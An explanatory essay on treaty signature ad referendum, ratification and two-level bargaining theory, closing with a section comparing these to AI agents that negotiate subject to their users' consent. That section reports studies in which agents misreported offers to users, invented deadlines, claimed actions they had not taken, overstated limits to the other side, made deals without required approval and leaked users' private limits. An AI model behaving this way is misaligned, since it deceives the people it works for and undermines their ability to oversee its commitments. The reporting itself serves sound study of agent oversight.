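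The Commission also removed the explicit rule that confirmation counted from the original date. It explained that, in principle, confirmation would still normally count from that date, and that the negotiating states should settle any exception among themselves. If a state named a later date and nobody objected, no dispute would arise. Article 12 of the Vienna Convention contains no rule on the date, so the Commission's explanation is good evidence of what the article means but is not part of the treaty.

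Even if Maren's signature counted from 1 March, Tolva would not necessarily have to refund the wine duty. The Commission wrote that confirmation made a state a signatory from the earlier date, but a state can be a signatory before a treaty binds it. Under Fitzmaurice's earlier draft, a treaty could not enter into force retroactively unless it expressly provided for this. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty that sets no starting date enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. Maren had not yet consented on 1 March, so Tolva could fairly argue that the treaty entered into force on 1 June. Maren would reply that a full signature on 1 March would have brought the treaty into force that day, and that confirmation had made its signature a full one from that date.

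Under the final text, a confirmed signature ad referendum is a full signature. The text does not fix a date, set a deadline or prescribe a form for the confirmation. Two governments that expect the date to matter can avoid a dispute by specifying it in the treaty.

### Four ways of putting a name to a treaty

The table assumes that the states have not agreed on some other effect. Its first row describes a treaty that binds on signature.

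| What the envoy does | Who completes the act, and how | Date from which it counts | What binds the state meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in full | Nobody; the envoy's signature is enough | The day of signature, though the treaty may start later | The treaty once it is in force, and the interim obligation until then |
| Signs subject to ratification | The state, by exchanging or depositing an instrument of ratification | The exchange or deposit, though the treaty may start later | The interim obligation |
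| Signs ad referendum | The state, by telling the other side or the depositary that it confirms the signature | In principle, the day of the original signature | Nothing in the treaty, and probably not the interim obligation |
| Initials the text | An authorised representative, by signing the treaty in full | The day of the later signature | Nothing in the treaty |

It is doubtful that a signature ad referendum creates the interim obligation, because Article 18 applies to a state that has signed subject to ratification, acceptance or approval. A government that has not confirmed its envoy's signature can say that it has not signed. Fitzmaurice's definitions support this reading, since they did not count a state as a signatory until it had confirmed. If confirmation takes effect from the date of the original signature, Maren might seem to have been under the obligation all along. But a court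 would probably avoid treating something Maren did in April as a breach of a duty it acquired in June, because that would be harsh.

Confirmation is less formal than ratification. No article prescribes an instrument for it, so a government can confirm its signature by diplomatic note. The government must still follow its own constitution. If Maren's parliament must approve any treaty that opens the bay, ministers need that approval before they confirm a signature that will bind the country.

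Initials leave a government freer still. China's envoy at the 1914 Simla conference on Tibet, Ivan Chen, initialled a draft convention on 27 April, but Beijing disowned his act within two days and never signed. His government could have refused just as lawfully if he had signed ad referendum. If it had then changed its mind, it could have completed his signature by confirming it, whereas after initials someone would still have had to sign the convention.

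### When envoys use the device

Fitzmaurice wanted to confine signature ad referendum to three situations. In the first, the envoy has negotiated on his own initiative, without specific authority from his government. In the second, his government has authorised him to sign, but the document conferring that authority has not arrived. In the third, the government is willing to help settle a text but, for political reasons, does not want to commit itself as far as a full signature would.

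Signature ad referendum has a different meaning for the other side in each of these situations. An envoy who has acted on his own initiative may be recommending the treaty to his government, and Fitzmaurice accepted that such a signature could carry that meaning. If the papers are merely late, confirmation should follow almost automatically. A government that has ordered its envoy to sign ad referendum has already considered the treaty and decided not to commit itself. Because the wording is the same in each case, the other side has to ask which situation applies.

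By 1962 Waldock thought the political use was probably the main one. He wrote that envoys mostly signed ad referendum on their governments' instructions, because the governments did not want to give "even the provisional consent" that a full signature implied. When a treaty needs ratification, a full signature does not bind the state to it, but newspapers still report the signature as support. A minister whose coalition is divided may want to avoid that impression without walking out of the conference.

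Shabtai Rosenne, the Israeli member of the International Law Commission, said in 1965 that in his experience the choice between signing, initialling and signing ad referendum often had more to do with politics than with law. He found it difficult to determine the exact legal significance of these differences. His colleague Grigory Tunkin agreed that practice varied widely and wanted rules that would apply only if states had not arranged otherwise.

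Milan Bartoš, the Yugoslav lawyer who chaired that meeting, gave an example that did not fit the usual categories. After the Second World War, Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed Trieste and the land around it. In London on 5 October 1954, representatives of the two countries, Britain and the United States initialled a memorandum that gave Italy administration of the city and left Yugoslavia all of the southern zone and a small strip of the northern one. Bartoš recalled that the ambassadors had authority to make a settlement and that it took effect immediately, with an indication that their governments would confirm it. Italian troops entered Trieste three weeks later.

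The initials were hard to classify, because nobody should have moved troops on the strength of them if they only fixed a text, and the governments had no obvious need to confirm them if they amounted to a full signature. The four governments had decided for themselves what effect the initials would have. The modest form was also politically useful, since it let Italy describe the memorandum as a practical arrangement and avoid saying that it had given up the southern zone for good. Italy and Yugoslavia did not sign a treaty on their final border until 1975. Bartoš concluded from the case that the Commission should avoid categorical definitions.

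Better communications have removed most of the need for provisional forms of signature when an envoy's papers are late. Fitzmaurice already allowed an envoy whose full powers were delayed to sign in full on the strength of a telegram, or a letter from his country's ambassador, if he produced the proper document later. Fitzmaurice called this practice very usual and convenient. In June 1962 the International Law Commission's drafting committee proposed that the other side "may" accept such a message provisionally. Tunkin answered that states usually did accept it, and asked for "shall". The chairman found that members seemed to agree.

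Waldock thought that once a telegram was enough to show an envoy's authority to sign, he should rarely have to initial a text because he was waiting for that authority. The same reasoning applies when an envoy signs ad referendum because he lacks the papers, and it applies more strongly now that a ministry can email a scanned document during the closing session.

Conferences have also given delegates less reason to sign provisionally on the last day by leaving treaties open for signature. Waldock described how the last days of a conference were often hurried, with delegates settling the final wording before their governments had seen it. A telegram does not help much if the ministry has not yet read the text. If the treaty stays open, a government can study it for some months and then have its local ambassador sign in full.

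Neither change helps a government that has read the text and can reach its envoy within minutes but still does not want to commit itself. It can tell the envoy not to sign, but then its name will be missing when the others sign. Signature ad referendum still lets it add its name without giving even the provisional support of an ordinary signature.

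## What a second decision does to bargaining

An envoy whose government can still refuse a treaty can tell the other side during the talks that the deal it wants would never pass at home. This sometimes gets his country better terms, but it can also lose it the treaty.

### The advantage of tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known argument that a negotiator can gain from having less freedom. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he considered bargains in which more for one side means less for the other. Later writers usually cite his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, which reprints the essay, for the claim.

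In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would take less. Each would rather give way than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other, so nothing fixes the price. The buyer then makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and would still rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, he has to accept that price. The seller's best way out is to find the third person and pay him to cancel the bet.

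Using an agent with limited authority can have the same effect as the bet. Schelling imagined a board of directors that authorises its buyer to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. He thought American negotiators were in a similar position when a statute limited what they could offer and Congress would not return in time to change it. Without such a limit, foreign governments might hold out, believing the Americans would rather concede than end the talks.

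The limit helps only if the other side can see it. If Maren's limit of 40 boats appears only in its envoy's instructions, Tolva has only the envoy's word for it, and an envoy allowed to admit 60 would also claim a limit of 40. Maren could write the limit into the envoy's full powers. Tolva would then believe it, but Maren could not easily agree to 45 boats if the talks required it.

In Schelling's American example, Congress sets the limit before the talks. A senate that votes after signature is harder to use as a limit, because nobody knows exactly what it will accept and both governments can try to change its mind.

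### The set of ratifiable deals

The political scientist Robert Putnam made the later vote part of bargaining theory. His *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) described a government as bargaining at two tables, one with foreigners and one with its own legislators, ministries and interest groups. He used "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement needs, such as parliamentary approval or a trade union's cooperation with an austerity programme. This section uses "ratifier" for whoever makes that decision.

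Putnam's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would get enough support at home to be ratified in a straight vote between that agreement and none. Two governments can make a treaty only if their win-sets overlap. A large win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also lets the other side push the negotiator further. A negotiator with a small win-set can say that he would like to accept the terms but could never get them ratified. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state several times reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

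Requiring a two-thirds vote almost always makes the set of agreements that could win ratification smaller than a simple majority would. The set also shrinks if voters or legislators would lose little by having no treaty. Dictatorships find it harder to claim that opposition at home limits what they can accept. Putnam quotes Yugoslavia's negotiator over Trieste, who later played down the difficulty of persuading the Slovenes because the government could always influence public opinion if it wanted to.

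Disagreement among legislators can enlarge the set of treaties they would ratify. Suppose 45 per cent would accept only treaty A, another 45 per cent only treaty B, and the remaining 10 per cent either. Each treaty could then win 55 per cent of the vote against no treaty. If 90 per cent would instead accept only A, the negotiator could get only A ratified.

Putnam distinguished two ways of breaking an agreement. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its promise but decides not to. In involuntary defection, a negotiator cannot deliver what he promised because ratification fails at home. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress did not approve the change.

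Other governments may find it hard to tell whether a government has chosen to defect or could not get the treaty ratified, and a government that has changed its mind has a reason to blame its legislature. Guizot's refusal in 1842 fits neither category neatly, because the obstacle he faced at home was political, not legal.

### Dividing 100

Suppose the fishing treaty would produce gains worth 100 for Maren and Tolva to divide. If it fails, both get nothing. Tolva makes a single offer, and Maren's parliament accepts or rejects it. Tolva knows that parliament will insist on either 40 or 60 for Maren, but not which. Let *p* be the probability that it insists on 60.

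If Tolva offers 60, parliament accepts in either case and Tolva keeps 40 for certain. If Tolva offers 40, it keeps 60 when parliament accepts, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise gets nothing. Its average return from the lower offer is therefore 60(1 − *p*). The generous offer is better when

40 > 60(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/3.

If *p* is one quarter, the lower offer brings Tolva 45 on average, so it takes the risk. If *p* is one half, the lower offer brings only 30 on average, so Tolva offers 60.

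Maren can therefore gain from its parliament without proving that parliament is difficult. If Tolva thinks the chance that parliament will insist on 60 is above one third, Maren gets 60 even if parliament would have accepted 40. Below one third, Tolva offers 40, and the treaty fails if parliament insists on 60. So treaties in this example fail only when Tolva thought failure fairly unlikely, and Maren does worst when its parliament is demanding but Tolva expects it to be easy to please.

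Maren's envoy will claim that parliament insists on 60. Geoffrey Harrison, a British diplomat who worked on the Trieste settlement, called complaining about constraints at home "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". Tolva would therefore value independent information about parliament's demand. With *p* at one half, Tolva keeps 40 if it has to guess. If it could learn the demand first, it would keep 60 half the time and 40 the other half, or 50 on average, so the information is worth up to 10.

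Sometimes a government wants to supply this information itself. Before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see German chancellor Helmut Schmidt, and later explained his political problems to Schmidt in person. According to Putnam, Carter convinced Schmidt that he could not lift controls on American oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. A negotiator in this position wants the other side to believe that the proposed deal will pass and that a slightly more demanding one will not.

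Now suppose Tolva's parliament must approve the treaty too. If both parliaments insist on 40, any division that gives each country between 40 and 60 will pass. If one insists on 60 and the other on 40, only that exact division will pass. If both insist on 60, no deal is possible, because they need 120 and have only 100 to divide, although both countries would gain from almost any division. If each parliament independently has an even chance of insisting on 60, a quarter of such treaties are impossible however well the envoys negotiate.

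Schelling had warned that both sides might limit their own freedom to concede and reach a stalemate. The example also leaves out a disadvantage that Putnam identified. A treaty that one side may fail to ratify is worth less to the other, which may ask for extra compensation for the risk. Tolva, for example, might have to order new boats before Maren votes. Tolva may even exaggerate its doubts about Maren's parliament to get a better offer.

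### A ratifier who can demand changes

If Maren's parliament can only accept or reject a treaty, it will approve one that gives Maren 40 if that is its minimum, even if Tolva would have given more. Suppose instead that parliament can demand changes, as the United States Senate did with the Jay Treaty. The envoys have signed for 50 each, but parliament knows that Tolva would give Maren 60 rather than lose the treaty, so it demands 60. Tolva has already made concessions to get the envoy's signature, and now it gives up another 10 without receiving anything in return.

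If Tolva expects Maren's parliament to demand more after the envoy signs, it will not offer 50 at first. It might offer 40 and keep the rest for the second round. The power to demand changes may then leave Maren no better off, since parliament has to win concessions that its envoy could have won earlier. The low offer is also risky for both countries, because the envoy may refuse to sign for 40, or parliament may mistake 40 for Tolva's limit and reject the treaty. Tolva could instead offer enough at the start to leave parliament little reason to reopen the text, but it would have to trust parliament not to demand more anyway.

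After Congress failed to approve the agreement on the American Selling Price, other countries had little reason to make concessions to American trade negotiators if Congress could change parts of the result. The Trade Act of 1974 therefore guaranteed a straight vote for or against the final agreement. To satisfy Congress, it also set up committees through which industries could advise the negotiators, so the groups most likely to object could comment before the text was final. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the next round of trade talks, said he spent as much time negotiating with industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

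A ratifier that can legally only say yes or no may still get changes if its refusal leads to new talks. China refused Chonghou's treaty of 1879 and recovered more land in the talks that followed. In a footnote, Putnam suggested that Senator Lodge may have opposed the Treaty of Versailles in the hope of a better offer. If so, Lodge misjudged the other signatories, who brought the treaty into force without the United States.

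### Ratifiers who hold out

Putnam left this kind of voting out of his theory, but it is central to the work of the political scientist Macartan Humphreys. In *Strategic Ratification*, he observes that most earlier models let the ratifier compare a treaty only with having no treaty. In those models, a ratifier makes no difference if it would accept whatever the negotiators would have agreed on without it. Otherwise, it can help or hurt the negotiator, because a small set of ratifiable deals excludes some he would have liked as well as some he wanted to avoid. Humphreys notes that a ratifier might help a weak bargainer and hurt a strong one.

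In Humphreys's own model, two negotiators take turns making proposals, and a ratifier votes on any proposal they both accept. If the ratifier refuses, the talks continue and the other negotiator makes the next proposal. Delay leaves all three worse off, and all three prefer any deal to none. The earlier models imply that such a ratifier has no influence. Humphreys finds that the ratifier usually helps the negotiator it constrains, because the ratifier can turn down an acceptable offer and wait for a better one.

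This is strong theoretical support for Schelling, but it has limits. The advantage can disappear if the negotiators are very impatient and the matter is hard to divide. It also disappears if each participant cares only about its own share, which Humphreys considers unrealistic because countries usually care about other effects of an agreement. Because everyone in the model prefers any deal to none, the model cannot show how often a country loses a treaty because its negotiators' hands are tied.

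A stronger position for the country may also be bad for its leader. Humphreys describes a model by Hayes and Smith in which voters cannot reject an agreement but can replace the negotiator with someone tougher. The foreign government may offer more to prevent this, but a strong rival at home can still leave the negotiator worse off.

### Evidence from European treaties

To test Schelling's claim, researchers need to know what each government wanted and what it got. The European Union's Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 is a useful case because fifteen governments negotiated the same text and then had to ratify it under different national rules.

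Hug and Koenig (2002) compared these rules and found that they helped explain the treaty's contents. The governments dropped about half the issues in the original draft to reach a consensus. This suggests that difficult ratifiers can protect their countries from unwanted terms by shrinking the whole agreement, which is a loss for governments that wanted the missing parts.

In a later study of the same negotiations, Koenig and Slapin (2004) found that member states did best when they had a hawkish parliament and were moderately divided at home. They thought such constraints might matter even more than the right to make the first proposal. But highly divided governments did poorly. This result is consistent with Schelling's argument if a badly divided government cannot show others which terms would pass. But it counts against the simpler claim that greater domestic division always strengthens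 a government's position abroad. With fifteen governments and one treaty, it is also hard to separate a parliament's effect from everything else that made a country influential.

Trade talks provide more support. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) attributes the EU's frequent successes against the United States to the constraints its institutions place on its negotiators. American negotiators also have to satisfy Congress, so this explanation holds only if the European constraints were tighter or more convincing.

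Governments can add a constraint by promising a referendum, as ten EU members planned to do for the constitutional treaty of 2004. Hug and Schulz (2007), in *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process*, argue that the effect depends partly on when a government announces the vote, because a referendum announced after bargaining ends cannot improve the terms. A referendum may also have no effect if parliament and voters already favour the treaty. Their evidence largely agrees with this. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitutional treaty in 2005, and it never came into force.

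### The cost of a slow ratifier

The largest body of evidence concerns delay. Haftel and Thompson (2011), in *Delayed Ratification*, studied 2,595 bilateral investment treaties that 176 states signed between 1959 and 2007. These treaties protect companies from one country that invest in the other. Of these treaties, 2,030 had entered into force by 2007.

The two researchers scored each country's approval rules from zero, where the legislature has no vote, to three, where at least one house must approve by more than a simple majority. They gave each pair of countries the higher of its two scores, since a treaty has to wait for the slower partner. They then estimated how quickly treaties entered into force, allowing for differences such as wealth, alliances and foreign investment.

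One model predicted that almost all treaties would be in force within five years if neither legislature had a vote, but only about half if the stricter country required a simple majority in both houses. Broader limits on the executive, such as courts and regional governments, had a smaller effect. Countries that had ratified more of their earlier treaties also ratified new ones faster.

Investment treaties have similar basic terms, so differences in their content probably do not explain much of the delay in ratifying them. That similarity also makes them a poor test of whether a difficult legislature helps a country win better terms. Haftel and Thompson did not measure this, so their findings show that a second decision can delay a treaty, but not what a country may gain in return.

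Delay matters because companies cannot use an investment treaty's procedure for suing the host government until both countries have ratified the treaty. Haftel and Thompson cite evidence that these treaties increase investment once they are in force but do little when governments have only signed them. Russia and the United States signed one in 1992. The Senate approved it quickly, but Russia had not ratified it almost twenty years later. American officials told the researchers that such failures usually surprised the negotiators. This fits the example of dividing 100, in which a treaty fails only when the other side had thought failure unlikely.

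Governments may stop negotiating with a country that has a poor record of ratifying treaties. A State Department official said that the United States hesitated to start talks with governments that "might not be able to follow through". Haftel and Thompson suggest in *The Politics of Investment Treaty Ratification* that the roughly 600 unratified investment treaties could make governments less willing to sign new ones. Schelling's negotiator gains from tied hands only if the other side is already negotiating and prefers an unfavorable deal to no deal.

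Studies of signed treaties leave out negotiations that failed before signing. Konken and Lee (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations*, collected these failures for the United States and Canada. They found that 33 per cent of the investment-treaty negotiations the two countries started had failed, as had 50 per cent of their negotiations for preferential trade agreements. Trouble over ratification may not have caused all of these failures. But if two governments with demanding legislatures gave up before signing, a study of signed treaties would miss the failure and overstate how much a demanding legislature helps a negotiator.

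## Two-stage commitment by AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task for someone else, such as finding a seller, negotiating the price and paying. Some recent designs let the agent settle the terms but leave the final decision to its user, the principal. The principal can read the terms and answer within a minute, whereas a legislature can take years to act on a treaty.

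No published protocol for AI agents appears to be modeled on treaty ratification or signature ad referendum, so the resemblance is only an analogy. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes a proposal for "Treaty-Following AI", in which an agent obeys its user but refuses to break a chosen treaty. The treaty in that proposal is a set of rules for the agent to follow, unrelated to how the agent makes commitments. The software company Salesforce has compared a common language for negotiating agents to "diplomatic protocols for machines", but only in passing. Legal scholars mostly start from private law. For example, *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the common law of agency and the economic theory of principals and agents.

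Lawyers who write about ratification by the users of AI agents tend to mean ratification in private law. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* gives the example of an agent that buys shares without permission for an owner who then knowingly keeps the benefit. It warns that relying on this doctrine would leave companies unsure whether a transaction binds anyone until the principal accepts or rejects it. A two-stage commitment avoids much of that doubt, provided the other side knows from the start that the user will decide.

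### Promising the same lorry twice

Programs that bid for work raised a related problem long before language models. In the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcing program awards the contract.

Suppose a program bids for jobs on behalf of a haulage firm with one free lorry, and three customers invite bids at once. Each bid has a one-in-three chance of winning. If the program bids for only one job, the lorry will probably stand idle. If it bids for all three, its chance of winning at least one rises to about 70 per cent, but it also has about a 26 per cent chance of winning two or three jobs with only one lorry to do them. Michael Schillo, Christian Kray and Klaus Fischer named this the "eager bidder problem" in 2002.

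One remedy is to make the first bids provisional. The customer picks the best bid and asks that bidder to confirm it, and the bidder commits its lorry only when it confirms. If the lorry is no longer free, the bidder declines and the customer asks the next one. This requires extra messages, and a customer may go through several refusals before finding a free lorry. The bidder keeps a second decision because its resources may have changed, whereas a government usually wants one because it may dislike the terms.

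Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed paid withdrawal in the 1990s. Both sides are bound immediately, but either can leave by paying a penalty agreed in advance. If the haulage firm wins a second job worth €300 more and the penalty is €100, it switches jobs and is still €200 better off, while the first customer has €100 towards finding another lorry. Sandholm and Lesser noticed that a party that wants to leave may wait, hoping that the other will leave first and pay the penalty.

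The United States used a version of this rule when it began auctioning many radio licences simultaneously in 1994. A bidder could withdraw a high bid, but if the licence later sold for less, the bidder owed the difference. Treaty law imposes no such penalty for refusing to ratify, although governments may suffer politically.

### Accepting subject to the user's consent

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., October 2026) reports an experiment with a consent step that closely resembles signature ad referendum. Two agents played one of seven bargaining games, such as selling a used car, dividing $100 or sharing out camping supplies. The researchers tested eight models from four developers, with the same model on both sides of each game.

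In half of the 11,200 runs, neither agent had a user to consult. Each received a written description of its user's preferences and could close a deal on its own. In the other half, one agent had a user, played by another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. This agent received no description and had to learn the preferences from the user, who briefed it before the talks and answered its private questions during them but could not see the messages between the two agents. When an agent accepted the current proposal, the software asked the user to approve the exact terms. If the user consented, the game ended with a deal. Otherwise the bargaining continued, and the agents could run out of turns without a deal.

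The side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. It gained most when haggling over the price of a single item or dividing the $100, and had no measurable gain in two games where both sides could do better by swapping items they valued differently. Agents with a user made smaller concessions and held out longer, averaging 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model without a clear gain, as its average of 1.7 per cent could easily be chance.

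A demanding ratifier can win a negotiator better terms, but the additional tests suggest that the user's power to refuse does not explain the gain. The gain vanished when the user was still present but only ever sent a neutral reply such as "I'll leave it to you". When the user briefed the agent properly and was passive afterwards, the gain was 7.0 per cent. In a further test with four of the models, the gain was 22.5 per cent when the researchers removed the consent step, compared with 24.0 per cent when they kept it.

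Most of the money therefore seems to have come from the user's guidance. Some of that guidance was probably about how hard to bargain, because the agents without users already had a full description of what their side wanted. None of the tests varied what the other agent knew about the user's veto, so they do not refute Schelling's argument, in which a negotiator gains only if the other side can see that he is not free to concede.

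Pan and colleagues found that agents sometimes presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit, a tactic the researchers connect with Schelling's 1956 essay. The rate rose from 2.9 per cent of runs without a user to 17.4 per cent with one. One user said it would accept less than its target and warned the agent not to claim otherwise, but the agent told the other side that the target was non-negotiable. These claims had almost no connection with better payouts.

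Agents also gave their own users false or incomplete information. In 14.3 per cent of runs with a user, the agent misreported an offer, claimed to have done something it had not done, or pressured the user with an invented deadline. The rate depended heavily on the model, at 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Misconduct towards the other side, such as false or misleading statements, also rose from 2.6 to 5.5 per cent. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of that increase.

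Removing the consent step cut misconduct towards users from 13.4 to 4.3 per cent in the four-model test. An agent that doesn't have to present the final deal has one fewer chance to misdescribe it. The drop is a poor reason to abolish consent, because users who are never asked cannot stop a bad deal.

In one run, the consent step let a user reject a deal that the user's own agent had misreported. Two agents were dividing books, hats and a ball, and the other side offered the user both hats and nothing else. The user's agent reported that the offer also included the ball, and the user told it to accept. The software then attached the recorded terms to the request for consent. The agent blamed "the system" for the difference and asked the user to approve the version with the ball. The user saw that the recorded offer was worse than the one the agent had described, and refused.

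A human user might not have compared them. The simulated users read everything they were given and never got tired or bored, so the experiment cannot show how often people would catch such errors. It also covered only two-party bargaining in English. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the misconduct, and one researcher checked its judgement by hand on only 20 negotiations. The researchers do not claim to know why a user's presence changes an agent's behaviour.

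### Keeping to a private mandate

An agent also has to know when to ask for approval. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench to measure whether agents respect the limits of their authority. It contains 1,764 invented scenarios, such as refund disputes, medical bills and private sales, each of which gives the agent two thresholds. Someone selling a bicycle might let the agent accept $500 or more alone, require it to ask before accepting less, and forbid it to accept anything below $400. These limits are hidden from the other side, like an envoy's secret instructions.

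In 30 per cent of the situations, the simulated principal tightens the limit during the talks, as rulers often did. Of the agreements the agents reached after such a change, 13 per cent met the old limit but not the new one.

An agent scores a "faithful success" if it reaches the right outcome, which is sometimes to walk away, without accepting terms below the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. The 17 models Liu tested succeeded in 6 to 75 per cent of scenarios, while a simple program following fixed rules succeeded in 92 per cent. Of the 13,755 agreements the models made, 48 per cent involved at least one breach of duty. Counting every deal as a success would have included those breaching duty.

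Agents made a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. Telling an agent to ask first is therefore not enough to give the user a second decision. For one model, Liu added ordinary code that blocked binding steps until the user had approved them, which removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. The model still gave away confidential information, so its overall score did not improve significantly.

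The most damaging secret to reveal was usually the principal's limit. Models stated it to the other side in 2 to 80 per cent of scenarios, and the scripted opponent then offered exactly that amount and refused to change its offer. When Liu made the rule-following program reveal its limit in a single sentence, the program lost its entire bargaining gain. A later consent step does little to repair the damage. The seller of the bicycle can refuse $400, but the buyer now knows that she would rather take $400 than keep the bicycle.

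These figures probably overstate the danger in everyday use. Liu's opponent exploits every disclosure, while current language models often fail to use such information. Liu also tested only models with published weights and at most 120 billion parameters, and ran them with little or no extended reasoning, so the best commercial agents may do considerably better.

### "Accepted" and "committed"

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) builds the distinction between agreeing and committing into a payment protocol. A negotiation between two agents becomes "accepted" when both agree to the latest offer. It becomes "committed" only when they attach a payment commitment, which names the buyer, seller, item, price, delivery deadline and arbitrator. The commitment is complete only once both agents have digitally signed it.

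An agent cannot sign by itself. A separate program holds the signing keys and checks each payment against the owner's rules before signing. The eight checks cover the size of the payment, the time of day, the recipient, the payment network, the type of transaction, whether this is a first payment, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. If the payment passes, the program signs automatically. If it fails, the request goes to the owner's phone, where the owner can approve, reject or modify it. The request expires after 30 minutes by default.

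For routine payments, this resembles the older certification model of ratification. The program checks that the agent had authority and does not consider whether the purchase is a good one. The owner makes a fresh judgment only about payments outside the rules.

Wang's protocol also deals with the haulage firm's problem, at least for money. The program checks the budget and reserves the amount in one step, so two simultaneous purchases cannot both rely on the same remaining $100. If a payment falls outside the rules, the program reserves the money once the owner approves it, so the money apparently stays available for other purchases while the owner decides.

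All of this depends on the agent having no other way to reach the signing keys. The software exists, but Wang has not yet published experimental results. One target is to block at least 90 per cent of unauthorised payments automatically while stopping or referring at most 5 per cent of legitimate ones. The full design seems unable to meet the first part, because a payment that fails the checks goes to the owner for a decision instead of being refused.

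In *CHEQ*, Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025) proposed a more general internet protocol for letting people confirm actions before their agents take them. The draft expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, prefer that the parties settle everything at the start. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa, with a travel budget of €2,000 and a €300 fee held in reserve. Before each action, the agency's agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract, and a program checks the proof. When the agent proves that the bookings and visa are complete, the agency receives its €300 without further approval from the family. The family therefore cannot withhold a fee that the agency has earned. The duty to ratify was supposed to give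 treaty partners the same kind of protection. But the family must specify in advance everything it might later object to.

### Buying one telephone

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent committed him to paying $900. Suppose Ana gives her agent the same task, lets it spend up to $400 on its own and tells it to ask her before spending more. A seller's agent offers a used phone for $480 plus $15 for delivery, and Ana's agent accepts, subject to her consent.

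The designer first has to decide what Ana sees. The agent's own summary is not good enough, as the case of the user who was promised a ball shows. The software should show the recorded terms, including the full $495, the phone's condition and the right to return it. Extras can matter more than the negotiated price. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) mentions a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Ana would also benefit from seeing any better offer the agent turned down, because the misreporting in the experiment by Pan and colleagues included leaving out important alternatives.

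Ana also needs to know when she may refuse. If she could refuse only when the agent had exceeded its orders, she might have to reveal those orders to the seller, as rulers once did with their envoys' instructions. The seller would then learn her limit and could use it in the next round. A right to refuse for any reason keeps her limit private, but it also lets her keep the phone reserved while she looks for a cheaper one.

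That freedom has a cost for the seller. Suppose Ana has until tomorrow to answer, and he could sell the phone to someone else for $470 today but only $440 tomorrow. If she refuses one time in four, waiting for her is worth 0.75 × $480 + 0.25 × $440 = $470 on average, the same as selling today. If she is more likely to refuse, he should sell to the other buyer today. A deadline of 15 minutes would remove most of the problem. Ana could instead pay $10 to reserve the phone overnight and lose the $10 if she refuses, which is a form of paid withdrawal.

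The software should set and display the deadline, whatever its length. One agent in the experiment told its user that it would complete the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. That message also treated silence as consent. In Britain, the government may ratify a treaty if Parliament stays silent for 21 sitting days, but Parliament knows the rule and has weeks to act, whereas Ana may be asleep. Wang's protocol treats an expired request as a refusal, which is safer for Ana, though she will sometimes lose a phone she wanted.

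While Ana decides, the two sides need an obligation like the one that binds states between signature and ratification. The seller should not sell the phone to anyone else before the deadline, and Ana's agent should not spend the same $495 on another phone. The designer must also choose whether the sale dates from the agent's acceptance or from Ana's consent. The drafters of the rules on signature ad referendum struggled with the same question. For a phone, the date of consent is simpler, unless a guarantee or discount is about to run out.

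Finally, Ana's agent should tell the seller's agent clearly that the acceptance depends on her consent. Otherwise, the seller may reasonably think he has sold the phone and turn other buyers away, and Ana may have to argue about whether her agent had authority to bind her. The agent should not disclose her $400 or $500 limit. The seller may ask for a little more to cover the risk that Ana refuses, but he will know that the deal is not yet final.

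### Approving without looking

The main objection to asking Ana is that people stop reading requests when they receive too many. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent.

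A high approval rate does not prove that people approved requests without reading them, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Spain's two-day ratification in 1750 is ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. The experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. People may well also read a request for $495 more carefully than a request to edit a file. Still, a person who approves almost everything offers weak protection against the rare harmful request.

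An attacker could exploit this habit. In Wang's example, the owner receives 50 review requests in 30 minutes and might approve a bad payment just to clear the list. The protocol does not yet limit the number of requests.

The obvious answer is to ask only about large or unusual deals. Suppose checking a purchase costs Ana $1 of her time, that one purchase in twenty is bad, and that a bad purchase wastes a fifth of its price. If she notices half of the bad ones, then checking a purchase of price *P* saves her on average

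1/2 × 1/20 × 1/5 × *P* = *P*/200.

Checking is worthwhile if the purchase costs more than $200. If constant requests have made the user so careless that she notices only one bad purchase in ten, the threshold rises to $1,000. Asking about small purchases can therefore make asking about large ones less useful.

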